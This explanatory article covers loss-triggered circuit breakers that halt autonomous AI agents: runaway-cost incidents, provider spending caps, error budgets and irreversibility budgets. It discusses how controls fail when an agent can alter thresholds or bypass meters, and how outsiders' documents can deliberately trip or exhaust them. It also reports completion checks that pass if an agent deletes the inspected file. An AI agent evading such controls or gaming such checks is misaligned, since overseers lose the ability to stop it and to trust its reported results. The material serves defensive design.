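# Loss-triggered circuit breakers for autonomous AI agents and the incentive to trip them deliberately

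## What is a loss-triggered circuit breaker for an AI agent?

A loss-triggered circuit breaker is an automatic control that halts an AI agent when its spending, errors or harm pass a set limit. An AI agent here is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, spending money or changing records, without a person approving each step. Companies now use such agents for real work. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes business agents that call other programs, adjust live systems and analyse operating data across several clouds. With that access, an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone checks what it is doing.

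### How an agent loses money in a loop

An agent works in a cycle. The language model reasons about the task and picks a tool, the tool's result goes into the record of the work so far, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or some limit stops it. Most rounds cost money because the model's provider charges for input and output text, and many tools have their own fees.

An agent can keep running up costs when nothing reliably ends its loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe a published project whose code kept calling the model as long as its replies contained web search requests. Each round also sent a longer message history than the last, so each could cost more. Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops of this kind and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, under 1% of those scanned, though the scan could find only loops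 visible in the source code.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the Mandiant report that shows how quickly an agent can run up losses, even with no attacker involved. A financial company had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the formatting tool it called failed on the record, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, over four a second, and ran up about $50,000 in charges, over $800 a minute. It also disrupted live transactions.

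Most losses on the public record are much smaller. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects and collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending. One user of a coding agent spent $235 in four days, and the worst case came to about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such complaints, so the cases show that the failure recurs but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Developers often shipped a fix within a day or two of the complaint, but users had already lost money by then.

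### The parts of a breaker

For an agent that buys company records from a data service at $2 a query, loss could mean the money it spends on failed queries. A circuit breaker for this agent needs a meter, a threshold, a window, a scope, a halting action and a reset rule.

The meter adds up the loss, and what it counts makes a large difference. Khan ran a looping agent under several kinds of limit and compared its spending with a cap of about half a US cent. Under limits on the number of steps, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap, because a step costs more with a wordy model than with a terse one.

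The threshold is the level of measured loss at which the breaker acts. The window is the period or run over which the meter adds up losses before starting again from zero. Together they set the agent's budget, which is the amount it may lose in a given window. If the operator sets a threshold of $100 per hour, the agent can still lose just under $2,400 in a day without reaching it. If the threshold is $100 per run instead, an agent that keeps starting new runs could lose any amount.

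The scope of a halt can be one action, one run, one customer's requests, one agent or a whole fleet. The halting action may be as mild as refusing the next query or as drastic as withdrawing the agent's credentials. The reset rule specifies who or what can allow the agent to start again.

The open-source package *brakes* (2026) implements these parts. Its meter records every model call and tool call. An operator can set limits on the number of actions in a trailing window, consecutive repeats of the same action, the share of recent actions that fail, and total tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) or total cost. The limits normally apply to a single run, which the programmer marks with a label. Runs with the same label share one count and one halt, and all unlabeled runs are pooled together, so forgetting a label does not turn off the protection. Once a limit trips, the package refuses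 every further action from that run until an operator resets it. By default, the halt is stored only in the program's memory, so a restart clears it.

The timing of measurement also affects how much an agent can lose. *brakes* counts each action before it runs, so the limit on the number of actions blocks the action that would cross it. An action's cost is known only afterwards, so the spending limit can stop only the next action. The overshoot is any loss beyond the threshold that occurs before the halt takes effect. For the data-buying agent, it would be at most one $2 query if the agent sends its queries one at a time. If the meter instead relied on a bill that updated once a minute, an agent making four failed queries a second could lose another $480 before the halt. Khan's own design avoids overshoot by setting aside a high estimate of each call's cost before making the call, but the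 default estimate ties up four to six times the actual cost.

### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers usually describe a breaker as having three states, named after those of electrical circuits. Current flows when a circuit is closed and stops when it is open. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, describes the states for a program that calls a remote service, and the same states can apply to the data-buying agent.

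At first the breaker is closed. Every query goes through, and the meter adds $2 for each failure. Then the data service breaks down, the agent retries, and the fiftieth failure within the hour brings the total to $100. The breaker trips and is now open, meaning it immediately rejects each new query without contacting the service. After a set time, say thirty minutes, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial queries through. If they all succeed, it closes and the total returns to zero. If any fail, it opens again and the timer restarts.

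Small changes to the counting rule affect what trips a circuit breaker. Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) gives a deliberately simple version in code that trips after five failures and resets the count after every success. A service that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds would never trip it. Fowler suggests a more refined rule that limits the failure rate, while Microsoft's version resets the count at fixed intervals rather than after each success.

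The half-open state suits faults that clear without intervention. A successful trial query is good evidence that a data service has recovered, but weak evidence that an agent has recovered if it began to loop because of a document somebody sent it, since the trial may not involve that document. *brakes* has no half-open state and leaves the restart to a person.

### Alerts, rate limits, approvals and kill switches

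Operators often run a circuit breaker alongside similar controls. *SPOQ* (2026), a method for running teams of coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a throttle at 90% and a halt at 100%. Only the halt is a breaker. The warning alerts a person but leaves the agent running, so its value depends on how quickly that person reacts. In the accounting case, a ten-minute delay would have cost more than $8,000. The throttle is a rate limit, which slows the agent down, but a slowed agent on a hopeless task can keep losing money until someone intervenes.

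An approval step holds one proposed action until a person decides on it. *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) separates approval from a halt by letting the control allow each action, pause it for approval, or terminate the run. Approval can prevent a loss, but it requires a person's attention every time, even when nothing is wrong. A manual kill switch has the same effect as a breaker, except that a person has to notice the problem and press it. In *brakes*, the two share one halt state, so an operator's halt affects the run in the same way as an automatic one and needs the same reset.

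### Why the agent must not control it

A circuit breaker doesn't work if the agent can raise the threshold, clear the count or route its actions around the meter, and this matters even when the agent isn't hostile. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents in four environments could estimate the budget they still needed and warn the user when success was unlikely. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stronger agents were not reliably better at the estimate (the correlation was about 0.35). The paper also found that training can improve this ability, which would make an agent's own forecast useful as an early warning. The forecast would still be a poor final safeguard, because the same faulty reasoning that drives a loop would also decide whether to end it.

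Designers put the breaker in the software that carries out the agent's actions. The model proposes a tool call, and separate code decides whether the call goes ahead. *brakes* gives the agent no tool that could disable the limits, and they hold even if an attacker's text has taken over the agent's instructions. The operator also sets the limits. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, argues that the level of risk at which an agent must stop should be calibrated for each deployment, not supplied by the model.

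An outside control can itself fail, for example because its database is unreachable or a check times out. If the system then blocks the agent's action, it fails closed, and if it lets the action proceed, it fails open. (This reverses the terms for the breaker's states, where "closed" means the agent is working.) Ugbomeh argues for failing closed, reasoning that uncertainty should make it harder for an agent to act. Churchill says the accounting agent failed open, because it carried on after its formatting tool failed. The drawback of failing closed is that any fault in the meter stops the agent, even if the agent has lost nothing.

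### Where the name comes from

The original circuit breaker is an electrical device that protects wiring. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a device that automatically opens a circuit at a predetermined excess of current, without damage to itself. The older fuse does the same job by melting. This Old House's *How Fuses and Circuit Breakers Work* explains that a blown fuse has to be thrown away, while a breaker can be switched back on.

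Finance adopted the term after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of US share prices, fell 22.6% in a day. According to the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, the US securities and futures markets adopted rules in 1988 that halt trading everywhere at once after a specified fall. The rules were meant to replace the improvised halts that happen when buyers disappear with orderly ones that everyone knows about beforehand. China's version failed so badly at this in January 2016 that regulators suspended it within days.

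Michael Nygard popularised circuit breakers in software with his book *Release It!*, which Hunt recommended as a new title in *Cascading Failures* (May 2007). Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, is not sure that the idea began with Nygard. The book's chapter on the pattern, O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, opens by describing how people started fires in their walls by plugging in too many appliances.

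Nygard's pattern mainly protects a program from a failing service that it depends on. A breaker for an AI agent is closer to a household electrical breaker, because it protects everything around the agent from the agent's own actions. But only people inside a house can plug things in, whereas strangers can influence an agent's actions through the email, web pages or support tickets it reads.

### Halting too late and halting needlessly

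A breaker can halt an agent too late because the threshold is too high, the meter is slow or the meter misses the loss. It can also halt an agent that it should have left running. This second error incurs a halt cost, which is what the operator and its users lose while the agent is stopped. The halt cost may be close to zero for an agent that drafts summaries, but for one that answers customers or settles payments it can exceed the loss the breaker was meant to prevent.

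Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, shows how a breaker's scope contributes to the second error. Suppose a database is split across several machines, one of which holds the customers whose names begin with A to H. If that machine is overloaded, a breaker on the whole database can either trip, cutting off customers from I to Z whose requests were working, or stay closed and be of no use. Brooker concludes that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. The same can happen to a fleet of agents under a single limit, where one customer's corrupted file could stop the service for all the others.

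Early circuit breakers on stock exchanges also risked tripping too easily. Gould (1988) warned in testimony that narrow limits would be self-defeating if they shut markets often. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later judged that the early close triggered by circuit breakers on 27 October 1997 had probably been unnecessary.

Lowering the threshold makes late halts rarer and needless ones more common. If nobody is trying to trip the breaker deliberately, an operator can weigh the two against each other using records of the agent's normal losses. A false trip is one that happens when nothing was wrong and nobody tried to cause it, and the operator can estimate how often these occur from the same records.

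That estimate no longer holds once somebody wants the agent to halt. A deliberate trip is one that a person or another system causes in order to stop the agent, and anyone who can cause losses can trip a breaker that responds to them. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the code and can only send the agent prompts, documents, links or support tickets, and they argue that such inputs can be enough to make an agent repeat its tool calls. Inputs that would leave the operator with a large bill if there were no limit will instead use up the budget and stop the agent if there is a breaker.

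If routine failures have already used $80 of the data-buying agent's $100 hourly loss threshold, the outsider needs to cause only ten more failed queries to halt it, and the operator pays for those too. Cutting the threshold to $90 would reduce the most the agent can lose in an hour, but the outsider would then need only five failed queries.

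## How do deployed agents stop when they overspend?

The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent its $50,000 on calls that cost about $3.30 each. It was losing more than $800 a minute, so how much a spending limit could have saved depends mostly on how often software checked the agent's spending.

Suppose the operator had set a $500 threshold. The agent would have reached it after about 150 calls, roughly 36 seconds into the loop. If software compared the total with the threshold every 30 minutes, the agent could spend about $25,000 between checks. With a check every minute, it could spend about $830.

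Agents often make calls in parallel, however. If 20 calls are in flight when the total reaches $500, the check can block the next call but can't take back those 20, and they add about $67. (At four calls a second, an agent has 20 in flight if each takes about five seconds.) As a rule of thumb:

overshoot ≈ (spending per minute × minutes until the halt takes effect) + (calls in flight × cost per call)

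Churchill argues that the accounting agent needed limits on its total spending and call rate, with a check before each paid action. Stopping it at its 200th call would have kept the bill to about $670.

### Caps at the model provider

The companies that sell access to language models offer the simplest caps. OpenAI's developer guide *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification when spending reaches a set amount, but the agent's requests still go through. A hard spend limit makes further requests fail with an error, so only the hard limit is a circuit breaker. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit.

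A hard limit can cover a whole organisation or one project within it, and both kinds can apply to the same request. OpenAI also approves a maximum monthly spend for each customer based on its usage tier. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that customers move to higher tiers automatically as their spending grows, so this maximum is a weak safeguard against a runaway agent.

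Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar arrangement. Each standard tier has a monthly cap, and a customer can set a lower one for the whole organisation or for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the account. When usage reaches a limit the customer set, Anthropic refuses further requests and states when access will resume. The customer can restore access sooner by raising or removing the limit. Mistral AI, a French model developer, also suspends a workspace that reaches its monthly limit, but its *Manage Workspace usage and limits* notes that workspaces have no monthly cap until somebody sets one.

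A monthly cap is poorly suited to stopping a single agent because it covers a long period and every agent on the account. A company that normally spends $20,000 a month on its agents can't set the cap below $20,000. Even if nothing had been spent yet that month, the accounting agent would have used up that amount in 24 minutes. Every other agent on the account would then have lost access too, possibly for weeks.

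Shorter windows and narrower scopes reduce the problem. Anthropic also offers a gateway, a program that sits between a company's developers and the model. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes daily, weekly or monthly caps on each developer's spending. Once a developer passes a cap, the gateway blocks the next request. It can act this quickly because it estimates each request's cost itself instead of waiting for the provider's bill, though the estimate may differ from what the company eventually pays.

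### When the bill arrives a day late

Cloud billing data arrive later than a gateway's cost estimate. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, reports that billing data at Amazon Web Services (AWS) can lag by up to 24 hours. The company's budgeting tool, AWS Budgets, relies on those data, so its alerts and automatic actions may come as much as a day after the customer has spent the money.

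In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The agent decided that the job needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then submitted its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the equipment each time. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

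If the charges built up evenly over the day, the agent was spending about $270 an hour, less than a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate. It still ran up thousands of dollars in charges because nothing measured the loss until the next day. A day's delay at the accounting agent's rate would have cost about $1.2 million.

The operator could have learned of the problem much sooner from AWS's logs, which record the launch of a server within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on launches as well as on spending. At $270 an hour, the agent would have spent about $45 by the time an alert arrived ten minutes after the launch. Somebody still has to act on an alert, so the article also recommends a rule that forbids an agent's account from launching expensive kinds of server. That rule doesn't depend on measuring spending, since AWS refuses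 the request before it costs anything.

Delayed billing data matters less when an agent loses money slowly. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000, or about $3 a minute. A daily check of day-old billing data could have ended the loop at under $10,000, but the team had no budget limit or live cost monitoring and learned of the loop from the invoice.

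### Budgets for a single task

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends giving agents much smaller budgets than a monthly cap allows, with separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day, and a check before every call. The cycle limit can catch a single runaway loop. The task limit covers everything the agent does for one request, and the daily limit catches high spending that continues across many tasks.

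AWS recommends slowing agents down as the daily budget runs low, so that busy but healthy ones can keep working. Separate cutoffs stop individual runs that have gone wrong. The guidance places both controls at a gateway outside the agent's own loop.

AWS also recommends limits on tool calls and on the growth of an agent's memory. A tool call costs money twice, once for the tool's own fee and again when the model reads the result. Text that stays in the agent's working memory costs money on every later call, so a loop can get more expensive as it goes on, even if each round looks the same. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 1,000 tokens in the first round and 100,000 in the hundredth. Over 100 rounds it reads about five million tokens, although the agent has added only 100,000.

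Many customers may not follow this advice. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* describes five levels of maturity. Companies at the lowest level discover overruns on their monthly bills. Those at the second have account-wide budgets and basic alerts, but limit only a few of the highest-spending agents. Automatic cutoffs become routine at the third level.

TokenOps, an open-source system from Microsoft, sets a budget for each run, which it defines as one task from the first model call to the last. Most cost controls count spending by access key, so they can't group requests by task. TokenOps labels each run and keeps the label as the agent calls tools, starts helper agents or hands work to another service, so every call with that label counts against the same budget.

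TokenOps can steer or halt a run before each call. At about 80% of the budget it steers, for example by switching to a cheaper model, shortening the prompt or telling the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps limits the length of the model's reply or halts the run. At 100% it refuses every call until an operator resumes the run. TokenOps also detects when the same action keeps producing the same result. It sends the agent a correction, then halts it if the repetition continues. This rule might have caught the accounting agent within a few calls.

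Microsoft's engineers make halting the last resort because stopping a legitimate run causes the outage they want to avoid. In one test, they gave a research agent search results with text cut off and prices hidden, so that it kept searching for information it could not find. Across 27 trials in two other settings, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished under the cap from 18 to 26.

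The comparison was with agents that had no limits, so it doesn't show how much steering adds to a plain cap. Finishing under the cap also doesn't show whether the cheaper model's answers were as good. Microsoft has not yet published figures for how often TokenOps halts a run that it should have let continue.

The table shows which of these controls can stop an agent's spending.

| Control | Spending it counts | Does it stop the spending? |
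|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Total up to a set amount | No, it only sends a notification |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Organisation or project, by month | Yes, with a slight overshoot |
| Anthropic spend limit | Organisation or workspace, by month | Yes |
| Anthropic gateway cap | One developer, by day, week or month | Yes, from the next request |
| Mistral AI spending limit | Workspace, by month | Yes, if the customer has set one |
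| AWS Budgets | Cloud billing data | Sometimes, but up to a day late |
| AWS agent budgets | Cycle, task or day | Yes, before the call |
| TokenOps | One run | Yes, after trying cheaper calls |

### Paying for a call before knowing its price

Even a check before every call relies on incomplete information, because the length of the model's reply is unknown until the model has written it. Telling the model to stay within a budget doesn't solve this. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets set in their prompts.

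A breaker can avoid overshooting the budget by assuming that each call will cost as much as it could, as Khan's does. Suppose a run has 40 cents left, and the next call will probably cost 10 cents but could cost 60 if the model writes the longest reply allowed. A breaker that checks only what the agent has already spent will allow the call and may overshoot by 20 cents. One that checks the worst case will refuse the call or shorten the permitted reply, but it can also stop runs that would have finished within budget.

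*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that lets an agent make several attempts at a step, with an independent check deciding whether each attempt succeeded. One attempt can involve many model calls, so a limit that applies only between attempts could let a single long attempt spend far too much. The software therefore enforces the ceiling during attempts as well. It also holds back part of the budget so that, after a hard stop, enough is left for a handoff note on the state of the work. With a $10 ceiling, for instance, the agent might work with $9.50 and leave 50 cents for the note.

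Their design also lets an operator calculate the maximum number of attempts before starting a run. Say a job has four steps with up to three attempts each, or twelve in total. If a later step reveals a fault in an earlier one, the work can go back for repair, which restores the attempts the earlier step had used. If the whole job allows R repairs, the maximum is 12 × (R + 1), so two repairs would allow 36 attempts. At a ceiling of $1 an attempt, the job could cost at most $36.

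The limit on repairs must apply to the job as a whole. If each step had its own allowance, two steps could send work back to each other forever, each restoring the other's budget. A single allowance caps the total number of repairs, and between repairs the agent can only use up attempts, so the job must end. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this.

### Several agents on one budget

Parallel agents can overspend even when each stays within its limit. Microsoft found this while testing an early version of TokenOps. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent that summarised them, and the two were supposed to share a budget of $2. But each ran as a separate process with its own counter starting at zero, so together they could have spent $4 while passing every check.

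The engineers moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and update. This fixes the error but creates a choice between speed and accuracy. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after each call, which is faster but briefly allows two agents to spend the same last dollar. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which requires a network request each time.

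Another approach is to divide the money beforehand. In Ye and Tan's proposed system, an agent that delegates work must give its helpers budgets that add up to no more than its own. An agent with $10 could give $3 to each of three helpers and keep $1. The helpers then don't need a common counter, because total spending can't exceed $10. But one helper may use up its $3 while another has $2 it will never use.

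In Ye and Tan's delegation tests, the helpers' budgets never exceeded the parent's. In a separate experiment with agents that repeatedly revised their work, contracts cut token use by 90% and reduced its variance by a factor of 525. Tighter budgets can lower the quality of the work, and Ye and Tan leave that trade-off to the operator.

In a January 2026 paper, Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents. All eight had timeouts and limits on the number of rounds. Seven fully supported token limits and the eighth partly supported them. None had budgets in money or a rule for dividing a budget among helpers.

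### Limits that do not halt anything

A spending limit can appear in the settings and still have no effect. OpenAI introduced monthly caps for individual projects in May 2024 and, according to the settings page, would reject requests beyond the cap. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change because it removed the risk of bankruptcy from a public demo that became too popular.

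A customer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Project limits not being respected*, that a test project with a $1 budget kept running after exceeding it, with only a warning email. The customer's company had dozens of projects and had treated their budgets as hard limits. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the monthly budget as a soft threshold that doesn't interrupt requests. OpenAI's current guide clearly separates alerts from hard limits, but a customer who set a budget under the earlier wording could easily have believed it would stop an agent.

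Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same fault in their own paper and software about enforcing limits. They found six cases where they had declared a limit in a readable place but did not enforce it anywhere. One of the six was an assumption behind one of their formal results. They also examined a catalogue of 69 agent loops and found 47 checks that could approve bad work when deciding whether an agent had finished a step. Some would pass if the agent deleted the file they were meant to inspect. All 47 were in code that had passed review and shipped.

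Operators can find such faults cheaply with the forum customer's method, which is to set a $1 limit on a test agent, let the agent run past it, and see whether the next call fails. To measure how far spending overshoots the limit when many agents run at once, they would need to repeat the test with parallel calls.

### Can an agent tell that it is about to overspend?

A fixed limit lets a hopeless run continue until the budget is gone. An agent that recognised failure earlier could stop with money left over. *BAGEN* (Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents can do this by recording them as they worked without budget reminders, then replaying each record to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model had to estimate a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible.

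The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for information, repairs to real software, and the management of a simulated warehouse over 24 weeks. The warehouse agents predicted their use of money, time and storage space, while agents on the other tasks predicted mainly tokens or turns. In all twenty pairings of five models with four kinds of task, the model underestimated how much it would still use more often than it overestimated it. In the best pairing, the model's predicted range contained the actual amount only about half the time.

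The models were also late to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their warnings became reliable only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget remained.

Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if software acted on these imperfect warnings and stopped each run as soon as the model declared it impossible. This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but it would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

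Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose an operator pays $1 a run for 100 runs, and 40 of them fail. Stopping early would save about $11 to $26 but lose two to four successful results. The operator comes out ahead if each result is worth $2, but loses far more than the saving if each is worth $50.

Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy in judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost ranges remained poor, containing the true figure at most 47% of the time even after further training. The tests kept forecasting separate from the work itself, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it had to do both at once, or how much the extra forecasts would cost.

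Neither a forecast nor a spending limit would have measured all the damage in the accounting case. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, so its loop could disrupt live transactions. A halt at $500 would have saved about 99% of the money, but by then the agent could have made around 150 attempts to correct the record, any of which might have disturbed a transaction. Churchill suggests letting such an agent only propose corrections, with a person or a second check applying them. The agent could still waste money in a loop, but it couldn't change the live records.

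## Can errors and harm be measured well enough to trigger a halt?

Money is the easiest loss for a breaker to measure. Every paid call has a price, all the prices are in the same unit, and the provider records them. The transactions that the accounting agent disrupted had no price. To count them, software would have had to recognise that a transaction had gone wrong and work out how much it mattered while the loop was still running.

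Ordinary monitoring doesn't measure errors and harm well enough to trigger a halt. The documentation for Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a toolkit for running agents reliably, warns that a dashboard can show every request succeeding while the agent has just approved a fraudulent transaction. Success here means only that the tool ran and returned a result.

### Error budgets and burn rates

Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, has a standard way of rationing errors. The operator sets a target success rate for some period, and the error budget is the number of failures that the target leaves room for. If an agent takes 100,000 actions in 30 days and must succeed in 99.9% of them, its error budget is:

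100,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 100 failures

A breaker that trips only at the hundredth failure could trip very late. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from a handbook for reliability engineers, recommends also watching the burn rate, which is the actual failure rate divided by the rate the target allows. The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. If every action fails, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget runs out in 43 minutes.

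Google suggests calling an engineer when a service has used 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and filing a ticket at 10% in three days. For the example agent, that means two, five and ten failures. A single rule can miss serious problems. If an alarm went off only at 36 times the allowed failure rate, a service failing at 35 times the allowed rate would use up its budget in under 21 hours without setting it off. Google also checks a shorter window, such as the last five minutes, so that the alarm stops soon after the failures do. A breaker needs this check too, because halting an agent that has already recovered prevents no failures.

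Microsoft's toolkit applies the same method to agents. Its sample settings send an alert at twice the normal burn rate, page someone at ten times that rate, and trigger a circuit breaker when the budget runs out.

The method works best for agents that act often. Under the same 99.9% target, an agent that handles ten requests an hour can fail only seven times in 30 days, and one failure uses about 14% of its error budget. Single requests often fail for temporary reasons, so a sensitive breaker would often halt such an agent unnecessarily. An error budget also gives every failure the same weight, so a failed search counts as much as a deleted database.

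### Who decides that an action failed?

Software can detect some failures directly, such as a bounced payment, a failed test or an error code from a tool. Deciding whether an agent refunded the wrong order takes judgement, and at 100,000 actions a month another language model will usually do the judging.

Such judges disagree with people and with each other. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants offer useful help that nobody asked for, compared an AI judge's verdicts of fail, partial or pass with those of human raters. The judge matched the human majority on 29 of 45 items. On three, it passed what people had failed or failed what they had passed. Judging helpfulness is more subjective than checking a refund, but *BenchTrace* (2026) found that AI models also disagreed about agents' mistakes. Two models labelled failures in records of agents at work, and human experts settled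 the conflicts. Across six tasks, the models' agreement on the kind of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A judge's false alarms distort the failure count most when real failures are rare. Suppose 100 of the agent's 100,000 actions are wrong, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the good actions. It will report about 1,100 failures, of which 999 are false alarms. The operator could measure the false alarm rate and subtract the expected false alarms. But if the rate then rose from 1% to 1.1%, the extra false alarms alone would use up the whole error budget.

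### Stop signals that need no judge

An operator can avoid relying on the judge by watching for behaviour that usually means an agent is stuck. For agents that manage server clusters, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) suggests several such signals. The breaker trips when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, when security policy repeatedly blocks its requests, or when a change doesn't improve the reading that prompted it. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a faulty database elsewhere, and the restarts make the outage worse. A cap on changes to any one object stops the restarts, and a person takes over the problem. The paper gives no measurements of how well this works.

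Some deployed agents already have limits of this kind. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, counts as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times or the same error three times, or when two actions alternate for six cycles. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier can block actions. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide to the feature, this mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the user must then approve each action.

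Repetition is only a rough guide to error, though. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on training agents to make fewer tool calls, examined 221 recorded runs and found at least one removable call in 183 of them. A breaker that tripped on any wasted call would have halted more than four in five of those runs. Some agents also need to repeat calls to do their work. The documentation for PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, tells developers to raise the limit or switch off the relevant detector if an agent has to keep checking a server's status.

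Checking whether a change helped probably gives the most informative signal, because it measures a result. The operator has to decide how long to wait before checking. If error rates take ten minutes to settle after a restart, a check after one minute would halt a repair that was working.

None of these signals appears when an agent makes a single wrong change that causes no error or refusal. Podala Narasimha concedes that policy can forbid actions known to be bad but can't be used to judge whether a permitted action is wise.

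### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo's *The Controllability Trap* (March 2026) proposes a budget for military agents that doesn't depend on anyone spotting an error. Each action has a score from 0, if the agent can fully undo it, to 1, if nobody can. Software adds up the scores, and the agent must pause for a person to re-authorise it once the total reaches the budget:

score of action 1 + score of action 2 + … + score of latest action ≥ budget

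A database query scores 0, and transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1. The commander sets the budget for each mission. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5.0 each and 25.0 as a group, so the group can use up its budget before any drone uses up its own.

Suppose a customer-service agent has a budget of 5.0. For each complaint, it reads the account (scored 0), issues a refund (0.2) and emails the customer (0.05). The total is 0.25 per complaint, so a person has to re-authorise the agent after 20 complaints. If the operator scores the email at 0.3 instead, the agent pauses after 10. If the operator scores it at 1, the agent reaches its limit during the fifth complaint, after issuing the refund but before emailing the customer.

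Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, class messages intended for outsiders as irreversible because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

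The disagreement extends beyond email. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale, and Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Because Sufi had helped draft the ratings and saw the AI's suggestions first, this is weak evidence of how far independent raters would agree.

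The right score for an action also depends on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In another test, restoring a file from a saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased a colleague's later edits. An action may therefore become harder to undo as time passes and other people make changes.

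Adding scores requires more precision than ranking them, because the sum treats five actions scored 0.2 as equal to one scored 1. Anthropic had a model rate the risk of almost a million tool calls from 1 to 10, and cautions that the ratings are better for comparing actions than as absolute values. A total of such ratings has no clear meaning. Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's measures still need calibration.

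### A wrongful refund discovered weeks later

Suppose the customer-service agent issues 200 refunds a day, averaging $80 each, and a misread policy makes 5% of them wrong. Every refund goes through, so an error budget based on failed calls stays untouched. The agent isn't repeating itself and nothing refuses its requests. If the company discovers the first bad refund after three weeks, the agent has by then paid out 210 of them, worth $16,800. (Chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment, can also reach a merchant weeks late.)

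It's also unclear how the breaker should count a loss discovered late. The window in which the refund happened has closed, and counting the loss in the current window could halt an agent whose fault the operator fixed a week ago.

An irreversibility budget would do a little better, because it counts good and bad refunds alike. At 0.2 per refund, a person would have to re-authorise the agent after every 25 refunds, or eight times a day. But someone who approves without checking the refunds will let the bad ones continue.

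Spot checks would shorten the delay. If an employee examined 20 randomly chosen refunds a day, the daily chance of finding at least one bad refund would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The employee would probably find the fault within a day or two, at a cost of about $800 a day. The breaker could then act on the errors found in the sample.

### One catastrophic deletion

Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the company's customer records. The error budget counts this as at most one failure out of 100. The command runs once and returns no error, so the agent doesn't appear stuck. The deletion gets the highest possible irreversibility score, 1, but the limit for that budget is 5. Cutting the limit to 1 would halt the agent only after the records were gone. Google makes a similar point about rare, valuable requests, where an alert arrives too late to help.

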